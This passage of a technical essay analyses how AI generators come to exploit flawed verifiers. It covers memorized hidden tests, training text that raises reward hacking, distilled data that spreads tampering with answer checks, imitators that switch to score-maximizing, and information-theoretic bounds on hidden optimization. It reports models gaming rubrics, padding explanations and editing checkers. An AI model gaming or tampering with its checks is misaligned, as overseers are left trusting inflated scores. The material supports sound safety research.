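Default settings can carry earlier developers' selection into a new project, and so can a language model's training text. Suppose the grid operator's engineers use a pretrained model with its published settings and never train or tune it on a verdict. They have added no selection of their own, but the model's training text may still have described their verifier or similar ones.

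### How text can carry a verifier's weaknesses

Published tests and reference answers show what a verifier checks and, by omission, what it doesn't. If the operator once put its acceptance tests online with examples of plans that passed, some of those plans may rely on the overrated gas station. A bug report can be more direct, since a complaint that the simulator lets the station ramp too fast also shows how to get a bad plan accepted until someone fixes the bug.

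Accounts of past exploits may make a model more likely to look for gaps in whatever is checking its work, even if they don't concern this verifier. If another utility trained its own planner against the same simulator and published the schedules, the text contains the results of that training even though it includes none of the simulator's verdicts.

These routes can have different effects. A generator *can* produce an exploit if it gives the exploit a nonzero probability, and it *tends* to produce the exploit if that probability is high enough for it to show up in ordinary sampling. It *knows* that the verifier will accept the exploit if it has information that distinguishes the wrong plans the verifier accepts from the ones it rejects. A planner that learned the wrong ramp rate from a data sheet tends to produce exploits without knowing anything about the verifier, while a model that has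 read the bug report may know about the flaw and almost never exploit it.

A count-based bound depends only on the tendency, because its ceiling is n times the exploit's base probability. But the bound needs the probability for the current prompt, and knowledge can make that probability vary between prompts. Suppose a model that has read the bug report relies on the gas station in one plan per million on ordinary evenings, but in one out of five when demand is so high that honest plans are hard to find. Tests on ordinary evenings would give a ceiling of 16 in a million for a best-of-16 search. On a high-demand evening, the 16 plans would have a 97% chance of including an exploit.

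### Recalling a hidden test suite

The clearest evidence that models can know a verifier from text comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers have widely used to compare models. Each task is based on a reported problem that an open-source Python project later fixed. The model gets the report and the unfixed code, and must write a change that passes tests it never sees.

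OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new parameter with a particular name, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name, roughly the right software release for it, and a note that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

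OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference fix and the tests, and could adapt its questions to the answers. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 was deliberately trying to draw out memorized material, this shows that the models had memorized some of it, but not how often that affects their ordinary answers.

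Most of what the models recalled was correct code, so a pass that depends on recall is usually not an exploit. Recall matters because the tests have other flaws. OpenAI's reviewers found serious problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed. The tests for many of these tasks reject correct solutions that differ from the original fix in some unstated detail, so a model that remembers the detail can pass when an equally good programmer would fail.

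OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases and recovered no complete reference fix. OpenAI later audited that benchmark and reported that the best pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models may explain most of the rise, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much is due to skill and how much to memory.

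### Reading about exploits

Training on text about exploits can change how often a model attempts them, even if the text contains no examples. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in preliminary experiments at Anthropic, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They had a language model write two large collections of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways that violate the intent of a request, and the other described it as never doing this. Neither collection contained examples of the behaviour.

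The researchers continued pretraining several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that invited shortcuts. In the largest model of one series, the documents about Claude reward hacking raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the opposite documents lowered it to 3.5%. One other model showed no increase. The measure is also rather loose, since some criteria, such as pretentious language, could apply to an answer that involves no hacking.

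In a programming test, the prompts displayed the grading code, including a weakness and comments that described it. After a round of training that rewarded only the format of answers, the model trained on documents about hacking tried to exploit the weakness in 0.09% of its answers, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither collection. At these rates, the probability that a best-of-100 search would select such an attempt is at most 9% for the first model and 2% for the second.

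More realistic training reduced these attempts to zero or to within the margin of error of zero. Smaller effects on milder behaviour sometimes survived. In another experiment, all the models did very little reasoning about how to maximize reward after supervised training. Reinforcement learning that encouraged hacking then produced substantially more of this reasoning in the models trained on text about a hacking Claude. So a low rate after training doesn't show that the text had no lasting effect.

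The collections contained 92 and 150 million tokens (word pieces), a volume that Hu and colleagues name as a key limitation. The documents described a general disposition, while the information about the verifier came from the programming prompts. The experiments therefore support the claim that training on documents can shift a model's tendencies, but they don't show how much effect a few bug reports in ordinary pretraining data would have.

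### Learning from another model's outputs

Developers often train one model on a stronger model's solutions, keeping only those that pass a check. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few of those solutions are exploits. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can also pass by tampering, because it can edit the program files it works in, including the one that checks the answer.

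OpenAI's o4-mini supplied about 16,000 solutions. It occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer, much like the imagined planner on a high-demand evening. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the check, including fewer than 200 cheats (about 1.2%).

Other models fine-tuned on this data still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning against the same check then quickly raised the rate in several of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but it cheated on 96% of problems when reinforcement learning followed the contaminated fine-tuning. It tampered with the check, as o4-mini had sometimes done, whereas a smaller model that had discovered cheating without any examples altered the problem. When the researchers removed the cheats from the data before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero after the same reinforcement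 learning.

Two of the eight models learned to cheat without any contaminated data, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even with it. In a separate test on three small models, the researchers kept the data at 2,000 examples and varied the share of cheats. Cheating grew more slowly with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%.

An engineer setting a search budget could measure the near-zero rate after fine-tuning and get a correct bound for a search over that generator. But the measurement would poorly predict the next generator's rate, because the fine-tuning had made a particular exploit much easier for later training to find.

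Some traits may pass between models through training data that contains no visible example of them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats while it continued sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes acquired the obsession. The effect was reliable in several OpenAI models, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

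If exploits could be transmitted this way, deleting every document that mentions the verifier would not keep a generator from learning them. It is far from clear that they could, since a flaw in a power-grid simulator is very different from a fondness for cats. The cause of the effect is also disputed. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small additions to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. If the title is right, the effect may have little relevance to full pretraining.

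### Mistakes the base already makes

A generator may get wrong outputs past a verifier it has no information about if its ordinary mistakes happen to be ones the verifier misses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* followed three families of small models trained on a flawed public test suite, and also sampled fresh programs from the models as they were before that training. It focused on 11 cases in which the tests repeatedly accepted the same wrong output.

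Some of the untrained models' programs passed the flawed tests but failed stricter ones. Among these, the wrong output was at least as common as after training in 9 of the 11 cases (7 or 10 if the samples are pooled differently). Among all the untrained models' programs, it was less common than after training in every case. The tests had apparently selected errors that the models already made, rather than introducing new ones.

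Nothing in the programs suggested that the models knew about the flaws. In the largest case, all 55 programs the researcher had confirmed as wrong differed from one another, and a search of the wrongly accepted programs found no signs of deliberate cheating. But "untrained" here means only that the models had not yet been through this reinforcement learning. The original tasks date from 2021, so the models might have read them, or other people's faulty answers to them, in pretraining.

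In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training greatly amplified a rare exploit. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* that the results may differ because each wrongly accepted program works on only one task, while tampering with the check works on every task. They have not tested this explanation on either study's models.

### Why an imitator keeps odd behaviour possible

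Even a generator whose training data contains nothing about the verifier gives some probability to behaviour that exploits it. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for a Bayesian base that imitates trusted people. The imitator gives every computable hypothesis about how the people act a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the hypothesis's length in bits when written as a program. It updates these weights on what the people did, then predicts the next action by taking a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

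Now take an event that has never occurred in the record, such as demand on the grid passing 60 gigawatts, and suppose that it eventually does. The argument goes like this:

1. For each hypothesis about the planners, construct a variant that agrees with it until the event, and afterwards does whatever earns nearly the highest possible score.
2. The variant's program is longer, because it must recognize the event, compute the score and search for good actions. If this takes Δ extra bits, the variant's starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
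3. The event has never occurred, so the variant and the original have made identical predictions about everything in the record. The data therefore can't change the ratio of their weights.
4. This applies to every hypothesis, so when the event comes, the variants together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight.
5. A policy that switches to maximizing the score at that moment therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, over its entire future.

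The switch counts against the allowance only once, however many decisions follow it. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch would use 693 nats. An allowance of 3.6 nats per evening adds up to 1,314 nats over a year, so an operator who enforced only the yearly total would permit the switch, even if no human planner would ever have behaved that way.

More data about the planners helps very little. It rules out past events as triggers for a switch, leaving only more complicated ones. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

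Limiting the number of candidates protects better here than a KL budget, as it did against the one-in-a-million exploit. A large enough KL budget lets a policy make an exploit certain if the base can produce it at all, however rarely, whereas a limit on candidates fails only if the base tends to produce it. That protection may weaken over repeated decisions if the generator's input includes its past plans, because an imitator gives more probability to odd plans once similar ones are in its history.

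### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral simulated a student in a conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines. A sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher for each positive reply from the student. The training strictly limited how far the teacher could diverge from what Mixtral would have written in its place, to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

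With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, so a long series of empty exchanges earned a good total. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because Mixtral itself soon assigned a high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the teacher learned this only partly. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

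In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the original Mixtral teacher's transcripts over the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time.

A policy can make a behaviour certain within 10 nats only if the base model gives it a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even this share of real conversations. The 10-nat teacher therefore probably stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but not of the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. Broken transcripts in web text might explain some of the probability Mixtral gives to silence.

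The experiment supports only part of the theory. Reinforcement learning steered an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. This doesn't confirm that high-scoring behaviour is generally simple, because silence would be simple whatever the classifier rewarded. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run.

### Taking the lowest probability

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that still has substantial weight, rather than averaging over its hypotheses. Suppose three such hypotheses remain. They assign plan A probabilities of 70%, 60% and 100%, and plan B 30%, 40% and 0%. The imitator then chooses A 60% of the time, never chooses B, and asks a person for help the remaining 40% of the time.

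If the imitator keeps the correct description of the trusted person among its hypotheses, it never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the person, so a policy that meets a KL limit against the imitator also meets it against the person. The imitator gives zero probability to an action the person would never take, so a policy that might take that action exceeds any finite KL limit. The designers can make it as likely as they want that the correct hypothesis is kept by setting a low enough threshold for keeping hypotheses.

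The paper describes this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". People must be available to help, although the requests become rare in the long run (the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over infinite time). Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using one where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the hypotheses that matter.

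The guarantee also covers only actions the trusted people would avoid. If the grid's human planners had relied on the same wrong data sheet as the world model, the imitator could rely on the gas station as often as they did, without asking for help.

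## Can the hidden optimization be measured?

Training on the verifier's verdicts, choosing among configurations and reading bug reports can all make a generator's proposals depend on where the verifier goes wrong. Engineers can't directly add up training rounds, configuration trials and documents, but *mutual information* gives them a common unit. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

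### One wrong data sheet among eight

Suppose the grid has eight gas stations and the simulator overrates exactly one, with each equally likely to be the overrated one. A generator builds all its plans around one favourite station. If engineers built the generator without using the simulator, its favourite is the overrated station only by chance, and the mutual information between the favourite and the overrated station is zero. If training on the simulator's verdicts always leads the generator to favour the overrated station, then knowing the favourite identifies which of the eight is overrated, and the mutual information is log 8, or 2.08 nats.

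For cases in between, write T for the favourite and E for the overrated station. The definition is

$$I(T;E)=\sum_{t,e}P(t,e)\log\frac{P(t,e)}{P(t)\,P(e)},$$

which is the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution from one in which T and E are independent. Suppose training finds the overrated station half the time and otherwise settles on one of the other seven at random. Matching pairs are then 4 times as likely as under independence and the other pairs 0.57 times as likely, so the information is ½ log 4 + ½ log 0.57 = 0.41 nats.

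Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used this quantity to bound selection bias. Their analyst computes many noisy estimates from one data set and reports whichever looks most interesting. Applied to a verifier, the result concerns each plan's error, meaning its proxy score minus its true value. Assume that the errors vary around their averages with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the selected plan carries I nats about the errors, the verifier overrates it by at most

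$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

on average, beyond what it would overrate a plan chosen blindly.

In the proof, I is the average of a KL divergence over the selected plans. For each plan, the divergence is between the distribution of errors when the search selects that plan and their ordinary distribution. Shifting an error's mean by Δ requires a divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²). So the average of Δ² over the selected plans is at most 2σ²I, and the average of Δ is at most √(2σ²I).

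Suppose the simulator in the example overrates plans that rely on the overrated station by 1 point and rates all others accurately. Its error stays between 0 and 1, so σ is at most ½. A blindly chosen plan is overrated by 0.125 points on average, and one from the half-successful generator by 0.5. The excess of 0.375 is within the bound of 0.45.

I includes only information about the errors. A generator may learn a lot from the verdicts about which plans really do run efficiently, but none of that counts toward I. Russo and Zou also simulated 1,000 estimates, one of which reflected a real effect. As they made the effect stronger, both the information and the bias fell, because the real effect increasingly determined which estimate was selected.

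### Adding the counted search

To add a best-of-n search, let G be the generator, including its prompt and settings, C its n candidates, K the position of the winner among them, and T the winning plan. E now stands for all the verifier's errors. Then

$$I(T;E)\ \le\ I(C,K;E)\ =\ I(C;E)+I(K;E\mid C)\ \le\ I(G;E)+\log n.$$

The first step holds because C and K determine the winner, and processing can't create information. The second is the chain rule. In the last step, the generator draws its candidates without consulting the verifier again, so they carry no more information about the errors than the generator does. K has only n possible values, so it can add at most log n. The average overrating of the winner is therefore at most

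$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\bigl(I(G;E)+\log n\bigr)}.$$

A search budget measures only log n and leaves out the hidden part, I(G;E). With σ = 1 and 16 candidates from an independent generator, the bound is 2.4. If the errors are also independent and normal and the candidates equally good, the true average is 1.8. If the generator instead has 100 nats of information about the errors, the bound is 14.3. Since I + log n equals log(n·eᴵ), the information has the same effect on the bound as multiplying the number of candidates by eᴵ. That factor is 8 for the generator that always finds the overrated station, and about 10⁴³ for 100 nats.

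The derivation fails for planners that revise their candidates after seeing scores. If a planner scores 16 plans, keeps the best, and draws 16 variations of it, for ten rounds in all, each round can add log 16. The ten rounds can therefore add 27.7 nats, whereas 160 plans drawn at once would add 5.1.

### The prior in PAC-Bayes theory

Learning theorists have a similar rule about which distribution a divergence may be measured from. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit how much worse a trained predictor does on new data than on its training data. They involve two probability distributions over predictors, a *prior* to start from and a *posterior* that results from training. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses a form in which the bound on the gap grows with the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior.

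The posterior may depend on the training data in any way, but the prior must be independent of it. Otherwise, an engineer could train a predictor, call it the prior, and report zero divergence however badly it had overfitted. An operator makes the same mistake by measuring a search's divergence from a generator already trained on the verifier, because that generator can already reflect the verifier's errors.

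A prior may use other data, such as data from earlier tasks, and this often tightens the bound. Similarly, the operator could train a base generator against a second simulator, provided the two simulators' errors are unrelated.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bounded the same gap by the mutual information between the training data and the algorithm's output. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) derives both kinds of bound from one inequality. An identity shows how they are related. Let P be a base that doesn't depend on the errors, R_E the distribution of the selected plan when the errors are E, and R̄ the average of R_E over all the errors the verifier might have had. Then

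$$\mathrm{E}_E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(R_E\,\|\,P)\bigr]=I(T;E)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar R\,\|\,P).$$

So the divergence from an untouched base is, on average, at least as large as the information. The last term is the part of the divergence that training would have produced whatever the errors were, including both layout habits and real skill at dispatch.

### Treating a fixed flaw as random

A fixed quantity has zero mutual information with anything, and the operator's simulator has one particular set of errors. To use the bound, engineers must treat those errors as uncertain by regarding the simulator as one draw from a population of simulators they might have built.

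The choice of population strongly affects how large I(G;E) can be, because a generator can't carry more information about the errors than the errors contain. If one of eight data sheets is wrong, I(G;E) is at most 2.08 nats, even after a million verdicts. If each of 1,000 components is independently wrong with probability 1/2, the maximum is 693 nats. Engineers who don't know what kinds of flaw their simulator has can't easily tell which population is right.

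The bound is also only an upper limit, because a generator may never use the information it holds. Russo and Zou give the example of an analyst who looks at one estimate and uses its value to decide which of the others to report. The choice carries a great deal of information about the data, but it causes no bias if the estimates are independent. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that weights can hold information about the training data that never affects predictions, and favors measuring the information in the predictions.

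### Rare exploits need a stricter measure

An average can hide rare exploits here, as it did with KL divergence. Let p be the chance that a plan chosen without regard to the errors is an exploit, and a the chance that the selected plan is one. Because mutual information is itself a KL divergence, the earlier argument about KL limits gives

$$a\ \le\ \frac{I+\log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

Suppose an independent generator produces 16 candidates, and the probability p that any one of them is an exploit is one in a million. This bound would allow exploits up to 25% of the time, but counting candidates shows that the true rate is at most 16 in a million.

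*Max-information* replaces the average with a worst case. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced it for analysts who use one data set repeatedly. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, state the guarantee in a form that carries over directly. If two quantities have a max-information of k bits, no joint event is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be if they were independent. So if a generator has k bits of max-information about the errors, each of its plans is an exploit with probability at most 2ᵏp, and

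$$a\ \le\ n\,2^k\,p.$$

This is the factor of n from best-of-n with one more factor for the hidden part.

Dwork and colleagues also proved a version based on description length, which is easier to apply. If k bits are enough to describe a result, it has at most 2ᵏ possible values, and adding up the risk for each value gives the same factor of 2ᵏ. Choosing among 200 configurations takes 7.6 bits. With 16 candidates and p of one in a million, the chance of an exploit is at most 0.32% if p holds for each configuration on its own. To keep the chance below 1%, the operator can allow 9 bits.

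Training on verdicts will almost always exceed that limit, and very little information is enough to do harm. If exactly one of a million possible plans is an exploit, 20 bits can identify it, and a generator that has learned them can reuse them every evening without learning anything more.

### One bit per verdict

An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, so if information about the errors reaches a generator only through verdicts, I(G;E) is at most one bit per verdict. This holds even if the engineers choose each question based on earlier verdicts, because the chain rule adds up what each verdict contributes given the previous ones.

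For a million verdicts and 16 candidates, the bound on average overrating is 1,177σ, which is too large to be useful. With accept-or-reject verdicts, σ is at most ½ and overrating can't exceed 1, so the bound allows every possible outcome once the information reaches 2 nats.

A predictable verdict carries less than one bit. If engineers can predict each verdict with 99% confidence, a million verdicts carry at most about 81,000 bits. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in SparseValidate, a procedure that lets an analyst check many results against held-out data and relies on most answers being unsurprising. But even 81,000 bits gives a bound of 335σ.

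Another approach adds noise to training so that no single record has much influence. A procedure is *ε-differentially private* if changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. By the bounds that Rogers and colleagues cite, training on a million records with ε = 0.01 has at most about 14,400 bits of max-information. If the records are independent, the bound falls to about 110 bits, with a one-in-a-million probability of failure. The verifier's flaws break this independence, because one wrong ramp rate affects thousands of verdicts in the same way. Training can therefore still pick up such a flaw, even if the noise hides what any single verdict revealed.

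### Updates small enough to count

Everything a generator has learned from training must be in the change to its weights, so the size of that change in bits limits how much it can have learned. The change is very large in ordinary training, but two papers from 2026 report making it very small.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. The training went through 7,500 problems three times and graded four answers to each problem every time. Those right-or-wrong verdicts could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers can hold only 208.

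Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made updates small to prove PAC-Bayes bounds. They trained a teacher model by ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained a student with only 3,984 adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded each number to one of five levels. In four domains, the update took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, including 4 bits to account for choosing the best of ten rounding schemes. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy on new questions was 6–11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and well above the untrained model's accuracy.

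The table shows what these figures would imply for the operator if a generator's only information about the errors came from the source in each row.

| Source of information | Information, at most | Bound on average overrating, 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4σ |
| Choice among 200 configurations | 7.6 bits | 4.0σ |
| Update by Morris and colleagues | 208 bits | 17σ |
| Mathematics update by Zhu and colleagues | 7,726 bits | 104σ |
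| 90,000 verdicts | 90,000 bits | 353σ |
| A million verdicts | 1,000,000 bits | 1,177σ |

Zhu and colleagues get a useful guarantee from 7,726 bits because they bound a different kind of error, which is the model doing well only because of which questions happened to be in the training set. Such luck averages out over 456,285 questions, so the 7,726 bits add only about 8 percentage points to their bound on the gap between performance on training questions and on new ones. A verifier's recurring flaw does not average out, because it affects new questions in the same way as old ones. An exploit that works on both would count as a success under their guarantee.

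Counting only the update also leaves out what the base model learned in pretraining. Both papers start from Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues mention that these are suspected of having been pretrained on similar problems. They also suggest that the model may already contain the knowledge needed for the task, so that training only has to change its style. If the pretraining data described a flaw in the verifier, a very small update could be enough to make the model use that information. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so other tasks may need more than 13 adjustable numbers.

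### Divergence from the last untouched model

KL divergence is the easiest substitute to estimate. Engineers can compute it from a sample of the trained generator's plans, using the last model that the verifier had not influenced as the base. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, uses the divergence from a reference model as the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound.

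The average divergence of one plan should not replace I(G;E) in the combined formula, because it limits how much information one plan can carry about the errors, and 16 plans can carry up to 16 times as much. In the first comparison of two generators, training moved the generator 0.37 nats. Adding log 16 gives 3.1 nats, but the winning plans were 5.1 nats from the untouched model. Multiplying 0.37 by 16 before adding log 16 gives a valid limit of almost 9 nats. It is better to measure the winners' divergence from the untouched model directly.

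Even then, the figure includes changes that have nothing to do with errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) could help to remove some of them. For the ideal policy π* under a KL penalty of strength β, it proves that the average score rises by exactly

$$\beta\,\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi^*)\bigr].$$

This follows from taking the logarithm of π*/π₀, which is r/β minus a constant, and subtracting its average under π₀ from its average under π*. The paper also estimates the best score obtainable at each divergence, using only the base model's samples. Engineers could use that curve to find the smallest divergence that would explain their generator's score, and treat any divergence beyond it as changes in layout and the like. The smallest divergence would still combine better dispatch with exploits, since both raise the score.

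The three practical substitutes fail in different ways. Divergence misses whatever the untouched model learned in pretraining, and a model free of the verifier's influence may not exist. A verdict count misses the same knowledge, as well as bug reports and anything else engineers learned about the verifier outside the log. It also includes every verdict from which the generator learned something true. The logarithm of the number of configurations is small enough to give a useful bound, but it covers only tuning. The count must include configurations that engineers would have tried if earlier scores had been different, and it misses the trials behind any default settings they accepted.

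None of the 2025 and 2026 papers described here separates information about a verifier's errors from everything else a model learns. In principle, engineers could do so by building several versions of the simulator with different planted errors, training a generator against each, and measuring how far each generator's plans diverge from the pooled plans of all the generators. The average divergence estimates the information that one plan carries about the errors. But it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of versions, so an experiment with eight simulators could detect at most 2.1 nats, and only for the kinds of error the engineers thought to plant.

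## What have experiments with imperfect verifiers found?

Engineers can measure the harm caused by what a generator has learned about a verifier's errors, even if they can't measure the learning itself. They train the generator on a flawed verifier, then score its outputs with a more accurate measure. Most of these experiments score one output per question, or average over single outputs. A budget that counts candidates would therefore be 1 both before and after training, even if training increased exploitation.

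### Weak and strong graders

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studied free-text answers to medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, which is a weighted list of things a good answer should contain, and a language model decided which items an answer satisfied. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and, separately, against a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies served as the better judge. On the model's answers before this training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

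Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the grader had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed below 30% and showed no upward trend.

The medical runs showed the same pattern on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained on the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its training reward did not reveal this decline, and a candidate count could not have revealed it either. The model trained on the strong grader was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

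Training seems to have produced more of the errors the graders already made, rather than new kinds. Both graders credited answers that met only part of an item, left the required point unstated, or only touched on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders, and those proportions hardly changed during training.

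The researchers also found a way to stop in time without consulting the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much lower a probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

The rubric's flaws remained even with a better grader. When panel members used the rubric, they preferred the answer from the model trained with the strong medical grader on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and very little penalized errors or padding. Overall quality still fell less with the strong grader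 than with a weaker one. On a seven-point scale, it fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

The study has one training run per configuration, so chance differences between runs could account for some of these gaps. However, the rising exploitation under the weak medical grader recurred with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel consists of language models, which may make the same mistakes as the graders.

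### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided using a fallible judge in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task whose correct answers can be computed. An access policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The model must explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which sets of features are enough to determine a decision.

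The true score combines precision P, the share of named features that matter, with recall R, the share of a sufficient set that the explanation names. Apart from small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, it equals

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose exactly three features determine a decision. An explanation that names only those three scores 1. One that names eight, including the three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the named features are sufficient gives both explanations the maximum score.

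The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact score and against seven kinds of degraded verifier. They measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. They did this before training, except for the language-model judge, which they measured afterwards. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

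| What the training verifier did | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed the exact score | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checked that the named features were sufficient, ignoring extras | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measured recall, ignoring extras | 13% | 0.692 |
| Checked only the decision, not the reasons | 50% | 0.714 |
| Misread each feature with 15% probability | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
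| Used a policy with one rule missing | 2% or 4%, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confused three related features | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Used a language model to read the explanation | 9% | 0.865 |

When trained against the two verifiers that ignored extra features, the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one run, the sufficiency check scored the final explanations at 0.940, while their true score was 0.667. The number of features the model named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The researchers scored one explanation per decision, so counting candidates would not have distinguished the padded explanations from those of the model trained on the exact score.

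Checking only the decision caused a different problem. The model almost always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all its attempts earned the same reward and it had nothing to learn from. It missed the improvement that exact training would have brought, but it didn't learn to exploit the verifier.

Three of the seven flaws did little or no damage. Deleting the most important rule changed about 10% of all decisions, yet a verifier with a missing rule still ranked explanations almost correctly, and the training method depends mostly on rankings. The language-model judge initially overrated explanations, so the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. But training against the judge did no measurable harm in the one run they tried. Their later audit suggests this was because the judge ranked explanations fairly well.

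Precise predictions didn't hold in a second implementation. In ten new runs with two models, the sufficiency check always left the model worse than exact training did, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. In three runs, it was within two standard errors of zero. The researchers ruled out several explanations for the smaller losses but didn't find the right one. A better starting model was more vulnerable, as raising one model's initial score from 0.672 to 0.764 increased the loss from 0.017 to 0.087.

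Even with an exact judge, engineers can miss the problem if they look only at the total score. In a test on real policies that the models hadn't been trained on, the model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, because naming nearly every feature happened to lower the score only slightly there. Its precision, 0.702, tied for the lowest.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

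*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a case where training against a flawed verifier made little difference. The study used reinforcement learning to train small programming models on 250 tasks. One group was rewarded based on the original tests, about three per task, and the other based on about a hundred extra tests per task. The setup was otherwise the same, with five runs per group in each of three model families.

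In the main family, the models trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other group. On new tasks, scored with the extra tests, they were only 0.20 points behind, and the study ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Both groups improved. The flawed tests inflated the training reward without measurably affecting what the models could do.

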